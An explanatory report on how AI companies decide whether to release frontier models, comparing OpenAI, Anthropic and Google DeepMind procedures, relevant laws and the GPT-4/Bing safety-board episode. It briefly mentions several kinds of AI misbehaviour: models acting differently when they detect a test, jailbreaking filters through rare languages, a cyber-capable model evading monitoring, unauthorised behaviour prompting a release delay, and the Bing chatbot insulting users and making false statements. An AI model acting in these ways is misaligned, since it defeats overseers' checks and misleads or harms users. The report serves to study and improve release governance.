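# Release reviews for frontier AI models and the pressure to release too early

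## What a release review decides and why a capable model is not enough

A release review is how an AI company decides whether, when and with what limits to release a new model to users. It includes the paperwork (test results, a risk assessment and a monitoring plan) and the meeting at which senior staff weigh it. People from research, safety, security, policy, legal and product take part. The review ends in a go/no-go decision to release the model, release it with conditions, delay it or cancel it. Reviews matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, because little is known about how the public will use them.

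Companies hold these reviews while rivals prepare their own launches and customers and investors wait. Spaceflight, aviation and medicine have longer records of safety judgements conflicting with launch dates and sales targets. Cases from such different fields can be compared by asking five questions: who could say no, what they knew, what deadline or incentive they faced, who decided, and what followed.

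### From finished training to launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron. The example is imaginary, but it follows published company procedures and guidance. Work on the review starts well before training ends. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes a process in which staff first compare the planned model with similar existing ones, which helps them choose tests and safeguards.

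Evaluators produce the test report over the next few weeks. They measure what Heron can do in dangerous areas, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and compare the results with capability thresholds. The company set these thresholds in advance to mark the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. The evaluators also bring in people to try to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. In this example, Heron stays below the threshold for biology but crosses the one for cyberattacks.

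A separate report covers the safeguards, which are technical and organisational measures meant to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking customers, and protecting the model against theft. Testers attack these measures and record what gets through. Heron's filter stops nearly every request for attack code in English but misses many in Swahili. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users get round.

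Reviewers then meet to decide on the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's procedure: the testing team reports any result above a threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders review the safeguards report as part of a "go/no-go decision". At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more tests or information, require further safeguards, or approve the model. Heron's reviewers set three conditions: engineers must repair the filter, only vetted security firms get the cyber functions for the first six weeks, and one named manager may switch those functions off at any hour. Each department head records a sign-off, and the chief executive approves the launch.

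On launch day the company publishes a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Signatories of the European code must also send the EU's AI Office a report giving their reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Monitoring staff can then watch for those conditions. If criminals start using Heron, or a new tool greatly extends what it can do, the company has to reconsider its decision. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI similarly recommends a new review for any update that significantly expands a model's capabilities.

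### What each department can see

Companies divide the work in different ways, and the defects here are only examples. Research staff know how Heron learned and how it works best. They may notice that the testers gave it ten minutes and no tools, while customers will give it days and a full set of tools, so the report understates its ability. Safety staff study Heron's conduct and may suspect that it behaves well because it has recognised a test. This suspicion is reasonable, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. Security staff may discover that a contractor's login opens a copy of Heron without any filters, which no examination of the model's answers would reveal.

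Policy staff consider people outside the company, and may object that Heron agrees too readily with its users and will encourage someone who has delusions. A lawyer may have to block a feature even with no objection to how it works. EU law, for instance, forbids software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. Product staff know how people will use Heron. If approving its actions takes one click and correcting them takes five minutes, many users will approve errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort. Product staff also bring evidence of what users like, but this evidence can mislead. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in user tests.

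How much protection several reviewers give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 serious defects and that each of four reviewers misses 40% of them. If the reviewers err independently, the first misses 400, the second misses 160 of those, the third 64 and the fourth about 26, so together they miss about 2.6%. But if all four rely on the same flawed test report, none of them will see a defect that the report leaves out. They may then all miss nearly the same 400, and four reviewers would protect the public hardly better than one.

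Real reviews probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 defects never appear in the report, and each reviewer overlooks a quarter of the other 800. Each reviewer then misses 400. Together, the four reviewers miss only about three of the 800, but they also miss all 200 unreported defects, so their joint failure rate is about 20%. A fifth person reading the same report could catch at most about three more defects. A second set of tests, designed and run by other people, might find the 200. This is the main reason the source of the reviewers' information matters, as well as the number of reviewers.

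### Why good test results do not settle the matter

People design tests to find dangers they have already thought of. OpenAI described an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods, and during limited internal use its staff saw failures that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting, also cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

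Harm also depends on who uses a model and how many people use it. According to OpenAI data that Bengio and colleagues report, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. There is no clear evidence that chatbots cause such crises, but a small trial can mislead because 3,000 typical users would include only about two people in this condition.

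Safeguards fail too. As with Heron's trouble with Swahili, users can sometimes get past real models' protections by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the usual answer, which is to stack several defences so that an incident occurs only if all of them fail. The arithmetic is the same as for the four reviewers, so stacking works well only if the defences have different weaknesses and no single trick defeats them all.

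Even with thresholds, the release decision requires judgment. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often apply thresholds without a safety margin, and that safety frameworks rarely explain how to add up different kinds of risk. It remains unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration rather than manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

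A company may also have a legal duty that good scores don't satisfy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, including by recalling a model. Sometimes a model's new ability is part of the risk. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

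### Between yes and no

Most of the options open to a review lie between a full launch and a cancellation. The company can remove a feature, forbid certain uses, or delay the model until further tests are complete. It can also release the model in stages, starting with small or selected groups and widening access as monitoring makes it more confident. For very risky systems, OpenAI mentions the option of releasing tools or technologies that an AI developed while keeping the AI itself back. After launch, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It can't do this once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have copied them. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer then cannot shut down systems that others have built. A review of an open release therefore needs stronger evidence than a review of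 a hosted one, even for the same model.

The strictest outcome of a review is a refusal to release the model. Under its 2025 framework, Meta does not release a model that would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic attack until safeguards lower the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, it stops development.

A company may use a model that it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The public is not directly exposed, but the internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions, and staff may use it to build the next model. A hidden flaw could then pass into the next model before anyone outside the company has seen either one. The paper found that governance of internal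 deployment appeared to be absent, and it proposed a dedicated oversight board inside each company. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that far less was still known about internal decisions than about public releases.

Some rules now apply specifically to internal use. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic was introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. A company with such a rule has to decide both when to use each model internally and whether to release it, and the internal decision usually comes first.

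### The case for releasing early, and the cost of waiting

People who favour early release regard it as a safety measure. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and gives three reasons for it: people get the benefits, society gets time to adapt, and the company learns from the present system how to make the next one safe. It argues that if progress comes in steps, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI account, written after two years of giving outside developers access to its models, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and that research alone would not have shown this. Supporters also argue on moral grounds that a model that helps with diagnosis or teaching does no good until people can use it.

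I

n the July 2026 episode real use did expose what tests had missed, so the argument has evidence behind it. But the use was limited, monitored and internal, and OpenAI could stop it. That supports a staged release much more than it supports a wide launch on an early date. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends the same order: trials in limited, experimental settings before a company considers full deployment. The argument also assumes that the first failures will be small enough to learn from and that their lessons will carry over to the next model. OpenAI itself cautions that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and accepts that some models may need to stay with trusted users.

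Everyone in the meeting can see that waiting means missing the launch date, losing publicity to a rival, and leaving the sales team with no new model to sell. The harm that a delay might prevent is uncertain, may come much later, and often falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the delay works, nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Bengio and colleagues list the same pressures among the obstacles to managing AI risk: competition can force a trade-off between faster releases and work on safety, many harms fall on outsiders, and legal liability for them remains unclear.

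Some invented figures show how this can lead even a careful, honest company to the wrong decision. Suppose a month's delay would cost Heron's maker $50 million and would remove a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. The company's own expected loss from releasing now is $10 million, so it gains by not waiting. The expected loss to everyone is $100 million, so the public would probably do better if the company waited, unless users lose a great deal from a month without Heron.

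Delaying a release does not always cost a company money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. But a company cannot count on that reaction, and some people still gain from a launch while others bear its risks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". They point to food and pharmaceuticals, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products.

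### Advice and veto

Under this kind of pressure, it matters a great deal whether a reviewer can stop a release or only advise against it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations. Suppose Heron's security chief objects to the contractor's login. If she has a veto, she can hold the launch until someone closes the login. If she can only advise, she explains the danger, and the chief executive may launch anyway. The minutes could record "security reviewed" in both cases, so a list of the departments present shows little about who could have stopped the launch.

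In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) model the veto on a rocket launch, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to win an argument first. They also want a named person to be responsible for each decision, and someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a yes to challenge it in writing beforehand. The record should show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They consider a power to stop only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

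Published frameworks are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon 10% on whether it designates people to advise and challenge management, because the company listed several reviewers but did not clearly give any of them that task. In the arrangement that the European Commission's code treats as sufficient for large companies, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, which gives that executive some independence.

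Giving several departments a veto can block sound models. If six departments each hold one, and each independently objects to one sound model in ten, about 47% of sound models would face at least one mistaken veto. A company might reasonably prefer a single decision-maker who hears all six departments. Who bears the burden of proof then matters more. Either the company must show that a model is safe before releasing it, or objectors must show that it is unsafe before they can stop it. If Heron's test report is incomplete, the first rule blocks its release and the second allows it.

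## Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, after hearing from an advisory group. Anthropic's chief executive makes that decision with an officer responsible for the company's safety policy. Google DeepMind has assigned approval of its most dangerous models to internal councils.

The published procedures deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so much of what troubled Heron's reviewers would fall outside them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a chatbot that encourages its users' delusions would probably not qualify. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for lesser harms, but the framework does not cover who decides whether those are good enough.

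### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical when it would open a new route with no ready precedent.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
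| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant security flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human intervention, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

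A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. It also expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described the revision as still to come. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

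Suppose that OpenAI had built Heron. The company would first run automated tests, and staff would compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then decide whether Heron had crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets its legal duties, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

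Heron reaches High in cybersecurity, so staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and the risk that remains. Heron's weakness in Swahili belongs in this report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the filter, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend repairs or a narrower release.

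The chief executive, or someone they designate, receives the recommendation, accepts the residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a launch by withholding its opinion. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

The board can reverse a release decision, but how much this helps depends on timing. OpenAI sets no deadline for informing the committee, and a launch does not have to wait for the committee. If the chief executive approved Heron on Monday for release on Tuesday, the board could still withdraw the hosted model on Friday, but it could not recover weights that people had already downloaded. The joint safety board that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft has no part in this procedure.

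The chief executive, or the person designated, also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, and the chair makes the final decision within the group. A member who keeps advising against launches therefore depends on the person who wanted to launch for reappointment. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used appointments to penalize such advice. Still, the arrangement protects its advisers less than Rosenbacke and colleagues want for a challenger, whose pay and promotion should not depend on giving approval.

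Other OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. They can report suspected breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning. For major launches, it also publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with some redactions. It makes no specific promise to record minority views or to tell the public when the chief executive has overruled the group.

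The framework also does not specify which team writes the two reports, and how OpenAI now organises that work is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

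In both accounts, different people lead the separate risk areas. It is less clear who, apart from Jain, assesses a model's dangers as a whole. This matters because the dangers interact. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get around the monitoring the company uses to control every other risk.

OpenAI has recently added controls that apply well before a release review. Under rules it described in August, an automated system monitors training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt is therefore enough to stop the work at this stage, whereas at launch the chief executive may accept it as part of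 the residual risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company was still writing the framework for this.

### Anthropic: two people approve, and others learn of it afterwards

Anthropic replaced the whole text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0 in February. It had revised the policy four more times by July, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

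The main document in Anthropic's procedure is the Risk Report, which appears every three to six months, not with each model. It covers every model in public use, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against their developers' intentions or by automating research. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, ask colleagues for criticism and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing or further developing the models. After approving the report, they send it with their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board.

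A launch can easily fall between two Risk Reports. Suppose Anthropic wanted to release Heron in October, two months after its last report. If Heron were significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish a separate analysis. If not, the system card could be the only new safety document. The policy's steps for informing the board and the Trust apply to Risk Reports, so those two bodies might not receive a comparable document on Heron before its launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer would still be involved, because the job includes approving relevant deployment decisions.

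That approval role gives the officer something closer to a veto than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints and removes the officer. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer at will, the officer is less able to withhold approval.

The board and the Trust normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. But if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which gives each a veto. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. The veto is a strong check on paper and applies where competition is most likely to influence the reasoning, but the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument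 played a major role. If the two executives do, they could avoid the extra vote by calling its role minor.

The Trust's powers have grown since February. Version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the revision history Anthropic (2026) published in May. It also entitled the Trust to regular briefings. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see the report almost uncut, though Anthropic may divide its sections among several reviewers. They can publish their disagreements.

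However, the reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board and the Trust, and then have 30 days to comment. A reviewer who found a serious flaw might persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model but could not delay its launch. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

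Some internal safeguards have become looser. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised criticism from "separate internal reviewers" and gave the complete report to all staff with regular security clearance. In version 3.4, it promises comprehensive internal feedback but doesn't require separate reviewers. At least 200 employees get the complete report, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it limited access because some information is sensitive and the company has grown. Even so, 200 people with the complete report are much more likely to notice an error than OpenAI employees, who have to request a summary.

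An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of part of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is the company's own model.

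Anthropic is also free to stop when its policy does not require it to, as version 3.1 of the policy made explicit in April. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Google DeepMind: approval by internal councils

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with broader assessments that end in an explicit judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and added Tracked Capability Levels for some domains. The 2025 announcement explains how the company assesses risk but not who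 makes the final judgement.

Google DeepMind was more specific about this in the framework's second version, from February 2025. When a model set off an early warning, staff prepared a response plan for approval by "corporate governance bodies". The company's examples were its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If the model had reached a Critical Capability Level, general release had to wait until the appropriate body found the safety case adequate.

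A council could therefore block such a model, at least on paper. But Google DeepMind did not say who sat on each council, which council prevailed if they disagreed, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them. Outsiders could not tell whether the council members were independent of the people who wanted to launch the model.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives more detail about the evidence behind a release. Staff outside the development team run "assurance evaluations", which give decision-makers a second source of information. These staff share their general findings with the developers but withhold the test questions, so that nobody can train the model to pass.

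### When a rival releases first

Each company allows itself some flexibility to respond to its competitors. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

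Suppose that OpenAI required Heron's filter to stop 99% of requests for attack code, and a rival then released an equally capable model whose filter stopped only 60%. OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, and lower its requirement to 80%. This argument is partly reasonable, since a strong filter on one model protects fewer people when criminals can easily switch to another. But if every company reasoned this way, each could move towards the standard of the most careless one while staying slightly above it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen, and the framework does not require its board to approve the lower requirement.

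Anthropic's policy works differently. In version 3.0 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone, because it feared that a careful company which stopped would leave careless ones to set the pace. It then made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
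- If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover the situation in which a careful company is under the most pressure. If just one careless rival has a comparable model, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but its executives would decide. They would need approval from the board and the Trust if they relied mainly on the rival's model to justify going ahead.

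In February 2025, Google DeepMind argued more generally that some protections do much less good unless all relevant companies adopt them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change made for this reason.

### The procedures compared

The Google DeepMind column below describes the approval procedure in the February 2025 version of its framework.

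| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments represented | "Cross-functional" advisory group, departments not listed | Specialists draft the report, departments not listed | Three councils, departments not listed |
| Members named | No | No, but the two deciding offices are specified | No, only the councils |
| Advice or veto | Safety Advisory Group advises, chief executive decides, board may reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Council must approve before general release of a model at a Critical Capability Level |
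| Route for dissent | Raising Concerns Policy; summaries on request | Anonymous reports, with a choice of recipient and access to a board member for complaints about the officer | None set out in the framework |
| Effect of a rival's release | May lower safeguards, with public notice, if they stay stronger than the rival's | May weaken the case for delay; strong safety at every rival obliges Anthropic to match it | May affect which protections the company adopts |

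None of these procedures gives legal or product staff a defined role in the release decision. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, which could include the general counsel or the head of product. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as a team of "internal safety leaders", which probably would not include either.

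Lawyers have a clearer role in writing OpenAI's rules. The General Counsel and the Chief Compliance Officer are among those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees the updates. The company also mentions regular legal and compliance reviews of its risk management, but none of this gives a lawyer the power to stop Heron. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts against the policy, but the policy doesn't require the legal department to sign off.

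Keeping product managers out of a safety review may protect it from people with sales targets. But the managers can still argue for a launch to the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue as well as safety. The review's record might then include the technical arguments for the launch but not the commercial one.

### What the law requires of the decision

Most of these rules are company promises that the company can change. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some of them legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty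 of up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 does not forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model, nor does it require them to give anyone a veto, name a decision-maker or get any department's approval. A company could comply by publishing a weak procedure and following it.

It is also unclear how far the law binds companies to their best-known policies. OpenAI's designated legal framework for California is its Frontier Governance Framework, while its Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a release. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If its chief executive released a model over the Responsible Scaling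 Officer's objection, that would apparently break the company's policy but might not break California law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind any release decision. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

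The EU Code of Practice comes closest to regulating the release decision. All three companies have signed it and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a model doesn't meet them, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. OpenAI has adopted the same rule and does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it enough.

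The company still chooses that level, but it has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the organisation for overseeing and managing risk. OpenAI has given oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. OpenAI has not said whether that board can stop a European launch that the chief executive has approved.

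## GPT-4 and the OpenAI-Microsoft safety board, 2022 to 2023

Before OpenAI adopted its present procedure, it shared a review board with Microsoft called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building its models into products such as the Bing search engine. Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the board's clearance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly misinformed colleagues about which features the board had approved and whether a later model needed its approval. These episodes contributed to the OpenAI directors' loss of trust in Altman, whom they briefly removed in November 2023.

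Much of the evidence comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, had sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Former executives and directors testified under oath. Other evidence comes from journalists, especially Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker that April.

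### What the board was supposed to do

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or its use in a later product. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. No law required this at the time. Microsoft said the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

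The public record shows much less about who sat on the board, how its members voted, or what would happen if one of the companies ignored it. In practice, people at OpenAI could disagree about whether a particular model needed a review, although Microsoft's description makes reviews sound compulsory above the thresholds.

It is also unclear how much an approval showed about a model's safety. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that there is no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. She said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

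### Microsoft's test in India

The New Yorker reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, before OpenAI released the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to this summary, users did not know they were trying GPT-4, and Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the companies' joint safety board.

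Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that GPT-4 had run in India before the safety board reviewed it, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not consider the test a huge risk in itself and was more worried about the precedent. Her concern is reasonable, because staff who get used to skipping reviews of fairly harmless models may also skip the review of a dangerous one.

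Reporters had found signs of early testing three years before the trial. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023, and the chatbot soon insulted people and made false statements. It told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Futurism reported that people in India had described similar behaviour on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that the tests took place in both India and Indonesia.

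Those complaints were the kind of evidence a release review needs. Someone who had read them in December could have asked Microsoft to limit conversation length before February. Microsoft restricted the chatbot's responses only after the public launch went wrong. The forum posts are weaker evidence about GPT-4 itself, because reporters found them before OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and a complaint about a strange chatbot does not establish which model it was running.

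A Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm the earlier testing to Futurism in 2023, but this left open whether Microsoft had needed or requested the board's clearance. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, the company did not at first reveal the Indian test or what it might have learned from it. Microsoft's claim that the board reviewed GPT-4 is compatible with Campbell's testimony, since the review could have followed the test.

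It is harder to establish how strongly OpenAI objected. Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft before the February launch and that Microsoft proceeded anyway. The New Yorker's account concerns the earlier test in India. If both are accurate, Microsoft went against OpenAI's advice twice within a few months. Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to move quickly, since it planned to put the technology into many products.

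The episode shows a weakness in any board shared by a model's developer and its distributor. Microsoft helped run the review but also controlled Bing, so once it had a working model, it could offer that model to users whether or not the board had finished. Even giving Heron's security chief a veto would not stop a partner that already had a copy.

A developer can reduce this risk by withholding the model until the board has approved its release in writing, or by making an unapproved launch a breach of contract. The contract would help only if the developer were willing to enforce it. For OpenAI, that would have meant a dispute with Microsoft, which was paying for much of its work.

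### The approvals that Toner checked

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. In late 2022, he allegedly told them that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* takes this account from Farrow's posts about the New Yorker investigation, so it is a second-hand report of journalists' findings and weaker evidence than the approval records would be.

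Even if the account is correct, it doesn't establish that Altman lied. He might have known the statement was false, but he might also have repeated a staff member's mistake or treated an expected approval as final. A summary can also be mostly true and still mislead. For example, if the panel had approved eight of ten features and left the two most dangerous undecided, directors who were told "the features are approved" wouldn't know that those two were still undecided.

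Farrow and Marantz put their accusations to Altman in several on-the-record conversations. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* comments that he could not seem to remember much about them. In a blog post on 11 April 2026, Altman acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 board dispute, according to AI Directory. That admission is about his management and does not explain what he told the directors about GPT-4.

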